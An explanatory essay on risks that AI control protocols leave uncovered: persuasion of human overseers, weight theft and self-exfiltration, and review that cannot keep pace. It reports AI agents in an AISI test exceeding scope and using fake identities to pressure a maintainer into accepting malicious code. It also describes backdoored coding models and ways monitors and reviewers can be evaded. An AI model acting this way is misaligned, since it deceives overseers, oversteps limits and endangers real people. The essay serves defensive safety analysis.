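# Risks that AI control protocols leave uncovered

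## What control protocols promise and what they take for granted

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how to use an AI system safely when nobody can be sure what the system is trying to do. Its main product is the control protocol, a set of rules for running an AI system that is meant to prevent serious harm even if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims different from those its developer or user intends. A protocol typically specifies who or what checks the system's work, which tools the system may use, and what happens when a check finds a problem.

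AI companies already rely on rules of this kind. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, admits in its policy statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research it therefore depends heavily on security and on sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed-off computing environment. These measures work only if the people in charge judge well, the model stays where the developer put it, and other conditions hold. No protocol's own rules can guarantee these facts about people, computers and organizations.

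### Why developers plan for a model they cannot vouch for

The more ambitious approach would be to show that the model is safe and rely on that alone. This is difficult because training adjusts a model until it behaves well on a large set of examples, but many different models could do well on the same examples and then behave differently in situations the examples left out. A proof that the training process is safe would have to cover all of those models and situations.

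*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI at the level of the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of its examples is the assumption that training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it honest. Unless a setting is specified, this is a claim about every setting, so one counterexample disproves it. If a tester searches hard and finds none, that is some evidence of safety but doesn't guarantee it.

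They also recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained coding models to insert security flaws whenever the prompt gave a particular year. The models still inserted the flaws after standard training in being helpful, honest and harmless. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment does not estimate how often it would arise by accident, but it does show that ordinary safety training can leave bad behaviour in place.

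Other routes to certainty are no easier. Mathematicians can prove that a neural network will never do a given thing, but so far only for small networks. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems. For some years developers could argue more simply that their models were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried. Shah and colleagues thought in 2025 that this argument might soon stop applying, and it now looks doubtful in at least one field. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

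So developers also try to show that the way they use the model would prevent serious harm even if it were misaligned. They have to show less this way, because the argument covers only one model in one kind of use, with people and software overseeing it.

Such an argument normally belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with the absence of unacceptable risk, not of all risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie the judgement to deployment "in a given context". Complete safety cases for the most capable models are still a goal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is building towards them and doubts that they can soon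 match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Monitoring and restricted affordances

Control protocols rely on monitoring and restricted affordances. Monitoring means that people or other software check an AI system's actions, outputs or reasoning to catch harmful behaviour. Restricted affordances are limits on the system's tools, permissions, data and network access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, further distinguish an affordance, which is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world, from a permission, which is the authorization to use it. In their terms, a connection to a company's code is an affordance, and the right to change that code is a permission.

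Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, to fix a fault in its billing program. The agent works on a copy of the code. It can read the internet but can send data only to a short list of approved sites. Shah and colleagues think this restriction may be feasible for coding agents, though not for human programmers, whose jobs involve too many different tasks. When it finishes, the agent submits a proposed change. A small, cheap model reads every submission and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger, more expensive model. Whatever still looks wrong goes to an engineer, who can approve the change, reject it, or order an investigation of the agent's other work. The change enters the live program only after it passes these checks.

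The engineer in this example is an overseer, a person with authority to approve, stop or change what an AI system does. Real arrangements are broadly similar. OpenAI monitors its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, with a system that alerts human responders when it finds evidence of a problem, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

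Monitoring and restriction partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If the monitor misses a bad change, narrow access limits the damage, and if the agent has too much access, the monitor may still notice what it does with it. Both also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches, Help Net Security reports. Every restriction takes away something an employee might have found useful. Both Shah and colleagues and Stix and colleagues recommend the old security rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires.

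This approach suits coding unusually well because the fallback is easy. If the engineer rejects the change, the old billing program keeps running. Shah and colleagues contrast this with an AI system steering a vehicle, where whoever blocks a bad action must immediately supply a better one.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Measures like these form only part of a developer's safety plan. Shah and colleagues sort severe risks into four areas, mainly according to who, if anyone, means harm:

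- Misuse, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. This is somewhat narrower than the usual meaning, since it requires harm and, in a loose sense, knowledge.
- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
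- Structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, so that correcting any single one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The areas overlap. A misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a malicious person to help it.

The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, by improving people's ability to judge its outputs and by looking for situations in which it would behave badly. The second is to assume that this has failed, treat the model as an untrusted insider, and rely on monitoring, access control, sandboxing and logs. The coding example belongs entirely to the second line.

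A separate programme covers misuse and includes security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The paper leaves out mistakes on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should handle them. It also leaves out structural risks, because a single developer can rarely do much about them and each tends to need its own remedy.

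### The safety claim and its five conditions

The case for a control protocol therefore depends on five assumptions: the overseers judge soundly, the weights stay in place, no copy of the model runs outside the protocol, the people authorized to use the model do not intend harm, and review keeps pace with use. If these hold, the protocol keeps the risk of catastrophe low even if the model is misaligned.

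| Condition | Failure that breaks it | The coding agent as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers judge soundly | The AI system persuades or manipulates the people who oversee it | The engineer approves a harmful change because the agent has talked her round |
| The weights stay in place | An outsider, an insider or the model itself takes a copy | The same model writes code on somebody else's computers, where the company checks nothing |
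| No copy runs outside the protocol | Agents run on the developer's own computers without authorization | A second agent works on company servers, and its changes never reach the review queue |
| Authorized people do not intend harm | Someone with legitimate access uses the system for harmful ends | A manager requests a harmful change and then approves it |
| Review keeps pace with use | The volume of work outgrows the people checking it | Changes arrive faster than engineers can read them, and approval becomes a formality |

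The last condition can also fail over years rather than weeks, as institutions hand so many roles to AI that few people remain in a position to review anything.

A protocol assumes these conditions, so it cannot supply them. Its checks apply only to work that passes through them, so they do not cover a copy of the AI running elsewhere. It also treats the overseer's decision as final, so a dishonest or deceived overseer can approve harmful work with no further check to stop it.

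The usual evidence for a protocol has the same limit. It comes from what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, in which a team of testers plays the misaligned model and tries to cause harm within a chosen scenario, while the protocol's defenders try to stop them. For the coding agent, the testers would submit harmful changes and the evaluators would count how many got through. Evaluators can learn a lot about the review queue from a good control evaluation, but they can't use it to estimate the chance that somebody steals the weights next year, because they decided beforehand which moves the testers could make.

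### Putting a bound on the total risk

Let C stand for a catastrophe involving the AI system. When C happens, either all five conditions held at the time or at least one of them had failed. The probability that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, and it follows that

P(C) ≤ P(C and all conditions hold) + Σᵢ P(C and condition i fails)

where the sum runs over the five conditions. The opening term on the right is the covered risk, the part that the protocol is there to reduce. The other five are uncovered. The bound requires no assumption that the failures are independent of one another. If two conditions fail in the same catastrophe, the sum counts that catastrophe twice, which is why the formula gives a ceiling on the risk and not the risk itself. How far below the ceiling the true figure lies depends on how often failures come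 together, a question that the section on combined failures takes up.

Each uncovered term is the probability that a condition fails *and* a catastrophe occurs, which can be far smaller than the probability of failure alone. Engineers at large companies sometimes approve bad code, usually causing nothing worse than an outage. If a condition had a 10% chance of failing over some period, and each failure had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, its term would be 0.5%.

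As an invented example, if the covered risk is 1% and each of the five uncovered terms is 0.5%, the ceiling is 3.5%. If researchers improve the protocol enough to cut the covered risk tenfold, to 0.1%, the ceiling falls by only about a quarter, to 2.6%. Even a perfect protocol would leave it at 2.5%. Keeping the old protocol and halving each uncovered term would instead lower the ceiling to 2.25%.

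No one has measured the real values, and other numbers could reverse the conclusion. If the covered risk were 20% and the uncovered terms 0.1% each, almost all the benefit would come from improving the protocol. In either case, a good result in a control evaluation concerns only one of the six terms. A developer who wants to quote a figure for the total risk has to estimate the other five as well, or at least give a reason for thinking they are small.

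### Are these gaps?

Some people object to calling the uncovered terms gaps in AI control. On this view, the security team should handle weight theft, and the board or the law should handle a malicious executive, so neither was ever the protocol's job. The plan that Shah and colleagues describe divides the work in a similar way. It treats theft by outsiders as misuse and leaves structural risks out of scope. It also doesn't cover governance, though it calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical measures. Stix and colleagues likewise separate governance, which includes policies and emergency plans, from technical measures such as monitoring. This division is sensible, because a research field needs limits and people should be able to design monitors without first having to reform corporate law.

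Developers often publish such limits. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, and not internal or external deployment. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements, applies to models deployed externally. In some cases it also applies to models deployed internally, but only for risks from circumventing oversight.

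The reply is that a decision to deploy concerns the whole system, so the case for it has to account for every way the system can fail. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, support this with a method from accident analysis in safety-critical industries. The method treats safety as a property of the entire arrangement of people, organizations and machines, and harm can follow even when every component behaves as designed. A monitor could therefore work perfectly and still not prevent a disaster if its job was too narrow. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, made a related criticism of company safety policies, with the first version of Anthropic's as her main example. She argued that they neglected catastrophes arising from collections of models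 or from long chains of indirect causes.

The two sides are mostly defending different claims. It can be true and useful to say that a protocol limits harm from a misaligned model under the stated conditions, even if no one has shown that the deployment is safe enough. The word "gap" is fair when a developer presents evidence for the first claim as though it settled the second, or when the division of labour leaves no one responsible for a risk. For example, the DeepMind plan defines misuse as use against the developer's wishes, which excludes harm ordered by the developer's own leadership.

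Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary, because some authors count security measures as part of control. Shah and colleagues in one place use "AI control" for everything that limits harm from a misaligned model, including access control, but elsewhere in the same paper they use "control protocols" more narrowly, for monitoring systems. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI treats monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another. On the broad usage, a sandbox that stops a model from copying its own weights to outside computers is a control measure, so the protocol covers that part of the weights condition but not theft by outsiders. Reclassifying a risk changes which team is responsible for it but not the total in the bound.

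## Persuasion of the people who oversee AI systems

A control protocol often ends with a human decision, like the engineer's in the billing example. If the agent has convinced her that a harmful change is safe, she approves it and nobody has broken a rule. The log records a reviewed change, approved by the right person. Restricting the agent's affordances doesn't help either, because the engineer has the permissions it lacks.

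An AI system can also persuade its overseers on larger decisions, such as whether to give an agent access to another system, close an investigation into the agent's earlier work, or release a model. The system under review is often a main source of information for these decisions. It wrote the code and can explain it faster than anyone else, so an overseer who ignored everything it wrote would probably judge its work less well.

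Control evaluations can miss persuasion if the evaluators use software in place of a human reviewer, or assume that a human reviewer catches a fixed share of bad changes. In both cases, they assume that the agent's explanations don't impair the reviewer's judgement.

### Honest argument, manipulation and over-trust

Overseers should sometimes change their minds. Suppose the engineer wants to reject a change because she thinks it will charge some customers twice, and the agent points her to the line that prevents this. If she checks the line, sees that the agent is right and approves the change, the review has worked. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier research in calling this kind of influence rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and sound arguments. Manipulation, by contrast, misrepresents facts or plays on people's biases and mental shortcuts.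 Deception is manipulation that aims to make someone believe something false.

An overseer can also approve harmful work because of over-trust, even when nobody has tried to persuade her. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its record justifies, or without knowing its record. It lets through a well-meaning system's errors as easily as a misaligned system's sabotage.

These problems need different remedies. A warning about manipulative language does not help an engineer who approves changes without reading them. But the problems can look alike to the person affected. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI advisor to argue for the wrong answer to one question after another, and had some participants consult it. When these participants learned the correct answers, they noticed that the advisor was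 often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate instruction as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether AI can out-argue skilled people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

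In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again afterwards. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models instructed to rely on information. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured every persuader's effect against that group.

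The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world-champion debaters. The "selected laypeople" had performed best in a tournament of 1,154 online workers. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

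| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 more per conversation, depending on results; practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
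| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8.50 more per conversation, depending on results; choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, with about £10 more per conversation and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat random laypeople by 8.2 percentage points and elite debaters by 4.6. In coaching meant to close the gap, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The 4.6-point lead comes from an analysis that pools three experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the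 debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. In the first two experiments, even the best individual persuader had an estimated effect 4.0 points below the AI's average.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, with a difference of 0.0 points between it and the coached debaters (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Without the limit, the AI produced 294 words in less than a second, whereas an elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limit also reduced the average number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations from 37 to about 12.

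Persuasiveness seems to depend heavily on the number of claims made, which accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a problem for oversight because a diligent reviewer will often ask for the kind of long, detailed explanation that persuaded these participants.

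In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, but the donations make it harder to argue that participants merely said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

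In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This decay is less reassuring about overseers than about lasting shifts in public opinion, because an engineer approves a change shortly after reading the case for it, and the change may do its damage long before she reconsiders.

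### From policy debates to code review

An engineer reviewing code differs from the participants, who discussed British policy online with no particular reason to be suspicious and nothing to lose by changing their minds. She has training and can run the code, and her employer can tell her to expect deception. Policy questions also leave more room for opinion than whether a program charges customers twice. Expertise may help somewhat, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

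The outcome measured also differs. To estimate the overseer term in the bound on total risk, a developer would need the probability that a trained reviewer approves a catastrophic action after the system has argued for it. The developer can't derive that probability from an average shift of about 13 points in agreement with a policy, or from the comparison with human experts, since an AI could be no more persuasive than a good debater and still persuade a reviewer often enough to matter.

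Format and training also affect how persuasive a model is. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 Americans single written texts on political issues instead of conversations. Texts by GPT-4, an older model, changed attitudes no more than neutral text did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by a modest 0.30 standard deviations. These results give some reason to think that a reviewer who reads one short explanation is less likely to be persuaded than one who chats at length, although the models differed as well as the format.

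Hackenburg and colleagues note two limits on AI persuasion. A system may be unable to reach the people it wants to influence, and people may dismiss arguments they recognize as machine-made. The first limit doesn't apply to an overseer, because she has to read what the system writes. The second may not protect her much. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the participants who talked with an AI advisor correctly guessed that it was an AI, yet AI advisors persuaded participants more often than human advisors did.

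An overseer also deals with the same system repeatedly, and could learn from this when to distrust it. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the advisor argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants on the fifth. They told participants that the advisor might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

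In the most demanding version, with 420 students, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and was very sure of, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, an advisor who had always been right persuaded 67%, and one who had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Students who had not learned the correct answers did not adjust to the advisor's record. The always-right advisor persuaded 38% of them and the always-wrong one 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

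People can learn to distrust a bad advisor if they find out promptly when it has misled them. Overseers get prompt feedback on some failures. An engineer knows within minutes if a change crashes the billing program, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and a misaligned system would have good reason to prefer that kind of harm. A developer could provide the missing feedback by mixing in changes with known faults and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. This seems a sensible extension of the result from Jones and colleagues, but they did not test it on working reviewers.

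In their last experiment, which compared AI advisors with human ones, all participants received feedback. On the final question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants, against 55% for an AI that had been right only half the time. For human advisors, the record made little difference (51% against 45%). A good record is normally a sound reason for trust, but a misaligned system that did honest work for months would earn the same trust, and the overseer would be most inclined to believe it when it finally argued for something harmful.

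The participants in these experiments were students and online workers, so the numbers should not be used to estimate the error rate of a professional security team. Feedback probably matters for professionals too, since a professional who never learns which of her approvals were mistaken has no obvious way to correct her level of trust.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an AI agent tried to persuade a real code reviewer in July 2026, during a test of AI models' hacking skills. The institute tested seven models by giving agents security challenges on a simulated network, and it ran the exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

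In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It used fake online identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which outside contributions to accept. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Its staff stopped the runs within about an hour of an alert from their general security monitoring on 28 July.

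The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI says the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted similarly in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or prohibited it from doing so.

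It is encouraging for oversight that a reviewer under deliberate pressure made the right decision, and did so on the job rather than as a volunteer discussing policy. But one decision doesn't show that such persuasion usually fails, because a method that worked nine times out of ten would also fail once in ten attempts. The contribution also came from strangers, whom open-source maintainers have good reason to distrust, while an engineer reviewing her company's usual coding agent might start with more trust. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a dependable technical barrier.

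### Shorter and slower messages

A developer could reduce the agent's opportunities to persuade overseers by limiting how much and how fast it writes to them. In the debating experiments, limiting both length and speed removed the AI's entire lead over coached expert debaters. But the limited AI still moved opinions about as far as those debaters, who had achieved 9.7 points, so an overseer facing it would be roughly in the position of someone facing a champion debater.

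The limits also reduce the information people get from the AI. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned from it and how strong its arguments were each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the information a reviewer misses will be true and useful. A developer would also have to enforce the limits with software, since the models in the study followed length instructions only loosely and the researchers had to adjust the targets every day.

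A stronger restriction is to remove conversation altogether. Jones and colleagues told some of the 420 students the supposedly correct answer without giving an argument. These hints persuaded 17% on the final question, compared with 42% for conversation. But conversation had also helped students tell true advice from false. On the earlier questions, among students without feedback who disagreed with the advisor, conversation persuaded over 81% when the advisor was right and 48% when the advisor was wrong. With hints alone, the figures were 25% and 32%, so correct advice was no longer more persuasive than incorrect advice. A reviewer who never questions the agent may be harder to mislead but also worse at recognizing when the agent is right.

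### A reviewer who has not talked to the system

One engineer can question the agent, which keeps the benefits of conversation, and a colleague who has not talked to it must then approve the change. The colleague sees the change and the test results but none of the agent's arguments, so they cannot be persuaded by them.

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer wrongly approves 20% of harmful changes and her colleague 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2% get past both. Now suppose the colleague reads the engineer's summary first and accepts half of her wrong approvals. Then 10% get past both. The summary may repeat the agent's arguments under a trusted colleague's name, so the second reviewer should reach a decision before seeing it.

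Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues tested such an arrangement, so their figures don't show what it would achieve. The low success of bare hints is at best indirect support, because those students saw the advisor's conclusion, while the second reviewer would see the work itself. The arrangement also takes more of the reviewers' time, which is scarce when AI produces work faster than people can read it.

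### An assistant that warns the overseer

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden", a separate AI model that reads a person's conversation with another AI model as it happens and privately advises the person when it suspects manipulation. The warden doesn't see the other model's private reasoning. It also cannot block anything, and the person still makes the decision.

The researchers recruited 120 people online and had each of them make four decisions in random order: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. In the other two it was honest. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest had none. The researchers deliberately used a weaker model for the warden than for the adversary.

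People made the decision the adversary was pushing for 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some might have made the bad choice without any prompting, but this affects the comparison less than the 65.4% figure because it applies to both groups. The warden reduced the adversary's success rate by 45 percentage points for the investment decision, 39 for file access and 38 for the board strategy. The 19-point reduction for the hiring decision was not statistically significant.

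The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, for instance, the warden too often misclassified an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer. Some of these wrong decisions did little harm. For example, participants often offered an honest coding agent a specific file instead of the whole folder it had requested.

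Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Let q be the share of conversations in which the AI has a harmful hidden goal. On the study's figures, a warden prevents about 0.35q harmful decisions per conversation and spoils about 0.086(1 − q) good ones. These amounts are equal when q is roughly 20%. If only one conversation in a thousand were manipulative, the warden would spoil about 245 good decisions for every harmful one it prevented. At that rate, a warden would not be worth using for ordinary purchases, but it could still be well worth using for an approval that could lead to a catastrophe. This suggests using wardens for a few high-stakes decisions rather than for routine ones, such as changes to the billing program.

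Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated 16,212 conversations in which an AI model played the person making the decision. Some of the 14 scenarios were closer to real oversight, including one in which a researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved problems found in testing. Averaged over all scenarios in the main set of simulations, a warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens no more capable than the simulated person reduced it to 13.5%, while wardens as capable as the adversary reduced it to 10.8%.

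That is encouraging for developers who trust only their weaker models, but the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did. The researchers therefore recommend using the simulation to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people give in. In a smaller comparison, the adversaries' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it sent a fixed warning. A developer would therefore want a warden that gives reasons, but the overseer might then trust this second AI system's arguments too much.

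Even the reduced rate of 30.4% would be far too high for a decision with catastrophic stakes. At that rate, an adversary would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful decision out of ten, if the decisions were independent. But a developer need not allow ten attempts. If the warden's messages also went to a security team, one confirmed attempt at manipulation could be enough reason to take the system out of service. In the study, only the person in the conversation saw the warnings, so the figures measure how well the warnings helped that person, not how useful they might be to a security team.

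## Theft of model weights by outsiders, insiders or the model itself

Monitors, wardens and human reviewers cannot control a copy of the model that runs on somebody else's computers. The loss of the weights is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a copied file and the developer may not know that it exists. By contrast, an engineer who approves one harmful change can reject the next, and her company can take the agent out of service.

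### What is in the file

A model's weights are stored as a very large file of numbers. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. The monitor, the list of approved websites and the engineers that the developer arranged around the model are separate from the file, so whoever copies it gets the model without them.

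Safeguards trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, offer little protection against someone who has a copy of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals, users can switch off any separate monitoring model, and the developer cannot patch weaknesses discovered later. A thief would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded such a model.

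*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains that the weights matter more than most of a developer's other secrets because they are the end product of the training data, the engineering and an enormous amount of computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the architecture, meaning the way the network is laid out, and computing power to run the model. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. These prices are out of date, but the gap between them shows why stealing a model is so much cheaper than building one.

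### Who makes the copy

An outsider, an insider or the AI system itself could take the weights. They start with different access and face different problems afterwards.

| Route | Who acts | Access at the start | What they still need once they have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside theft | A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service | None, beyond what they can gain by hacking, bribery or a break-in | Computers that can run the model, and some knowledge of its architecture |
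| Insider theft | An employee, contractor or supplier | Legitimate access to some systems, perhaps including the weights | Computers, or a buyer who has them |
| Self-exfiltration | The AI system, copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control | The tools and permissions that its work requires | Outside computers, a way to pay for them, and a way to keep running there |

These routes to theft can overlap. RAND's list of methods includes bribing employees, extorting them and getting a candidate hired, all of which let outsiders steal the weights through an insider. An AI system might also persuade an engineer to copy the weights, in which case the failure of one condition would cause another to fail.

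A model does not gain access to its own weights just by running on them, which complicates self-exfiltration. The server reads the weights, while the agent can reach only what its tools and permissions allow. A coding agent repairing a billing program would normally have no permission to open the weights file. An agent that helps maintain the developer's own servers might need much less additional access to reach it.

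A control protocol restricts what the model can do, so it offers some protection against self-exfiltration, but none against a system administrator who copies the weights to a disk. If the stolen model is misaligned, the thief will probably run it without the developer's monitoring, and may not know that it needs monitoring.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

Most of the vocabulary people now use for weight security comes from the RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff from leading AI companies. With their help it compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Several categories cover physical entry, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of employees, which have little to do with hacking as most people picture it. Attackers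 have already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

Before compiling this list, RAND had divided attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", according to their resources and skill. Each category includes everything that the weaker ones can do. A security level is the protection that a developer needs against the category with the same number:

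- Security Level 2 (SL2) protects against professional criminals looking for an easy opportunity, but not against crime syndicates or insiders.
- SL3 is the lowest level meant to deal with insiders and organized crime.
- SL5 is for top-priority operations by the most capable states.

SL1 is for attackers weaker than the opportunists, and SL4 lies between organized crime and the top-priority state operations.

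RAND assigned measures to levels by asking the experts to rate how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method first appears at the lowest level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a developer doesn't need to defend against them until it aims for SL4 or SL5.

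These scores describe one operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as a success if it gets closer to the weights, even without stealing them, so the scores are not the chance that someone steals a model. A developer also faces more than one operation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each attempt had a 2% chance of ending in theft, the chance of at least one theft in 50 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

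The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and they agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed about espionage, physical intrusion and what the strongest states can do, which is unfortunate because the expensive security levels are meant to stop these threats.

RAND suspects that its estimates are too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states, and that most of these intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Few thefts of frontier models are publicly known. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, or two on a looser reading, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A developer can't tell from this list alone whether such thefts are rare or the successful ones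 stay secret.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements a developer could follow. The first draft, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families, based on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is deliberately limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specially designed chips and a programme for vetting staff, because a developer that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to start on them now.

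Much of the standard's design depends on a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network, inside a single building, that holds the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Only tested, cryptographically signed software may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Two authorized people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. AI systems may write and run their own experiments elsewhere on the protected network, on confined machines with limited privileges.

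These rules restrict insiders as much as outsiders, and staff face further requirements. Each job has one of five sensitivity levels, and the most trusted staff face background checks, interviews, close monitoring and restrictions after they leave. According to the standard, private companies have a limited ability to vet people and may need help from the government. The standard also classes a self-exfiltrating AI system as a separate insider threat, but this draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for it.

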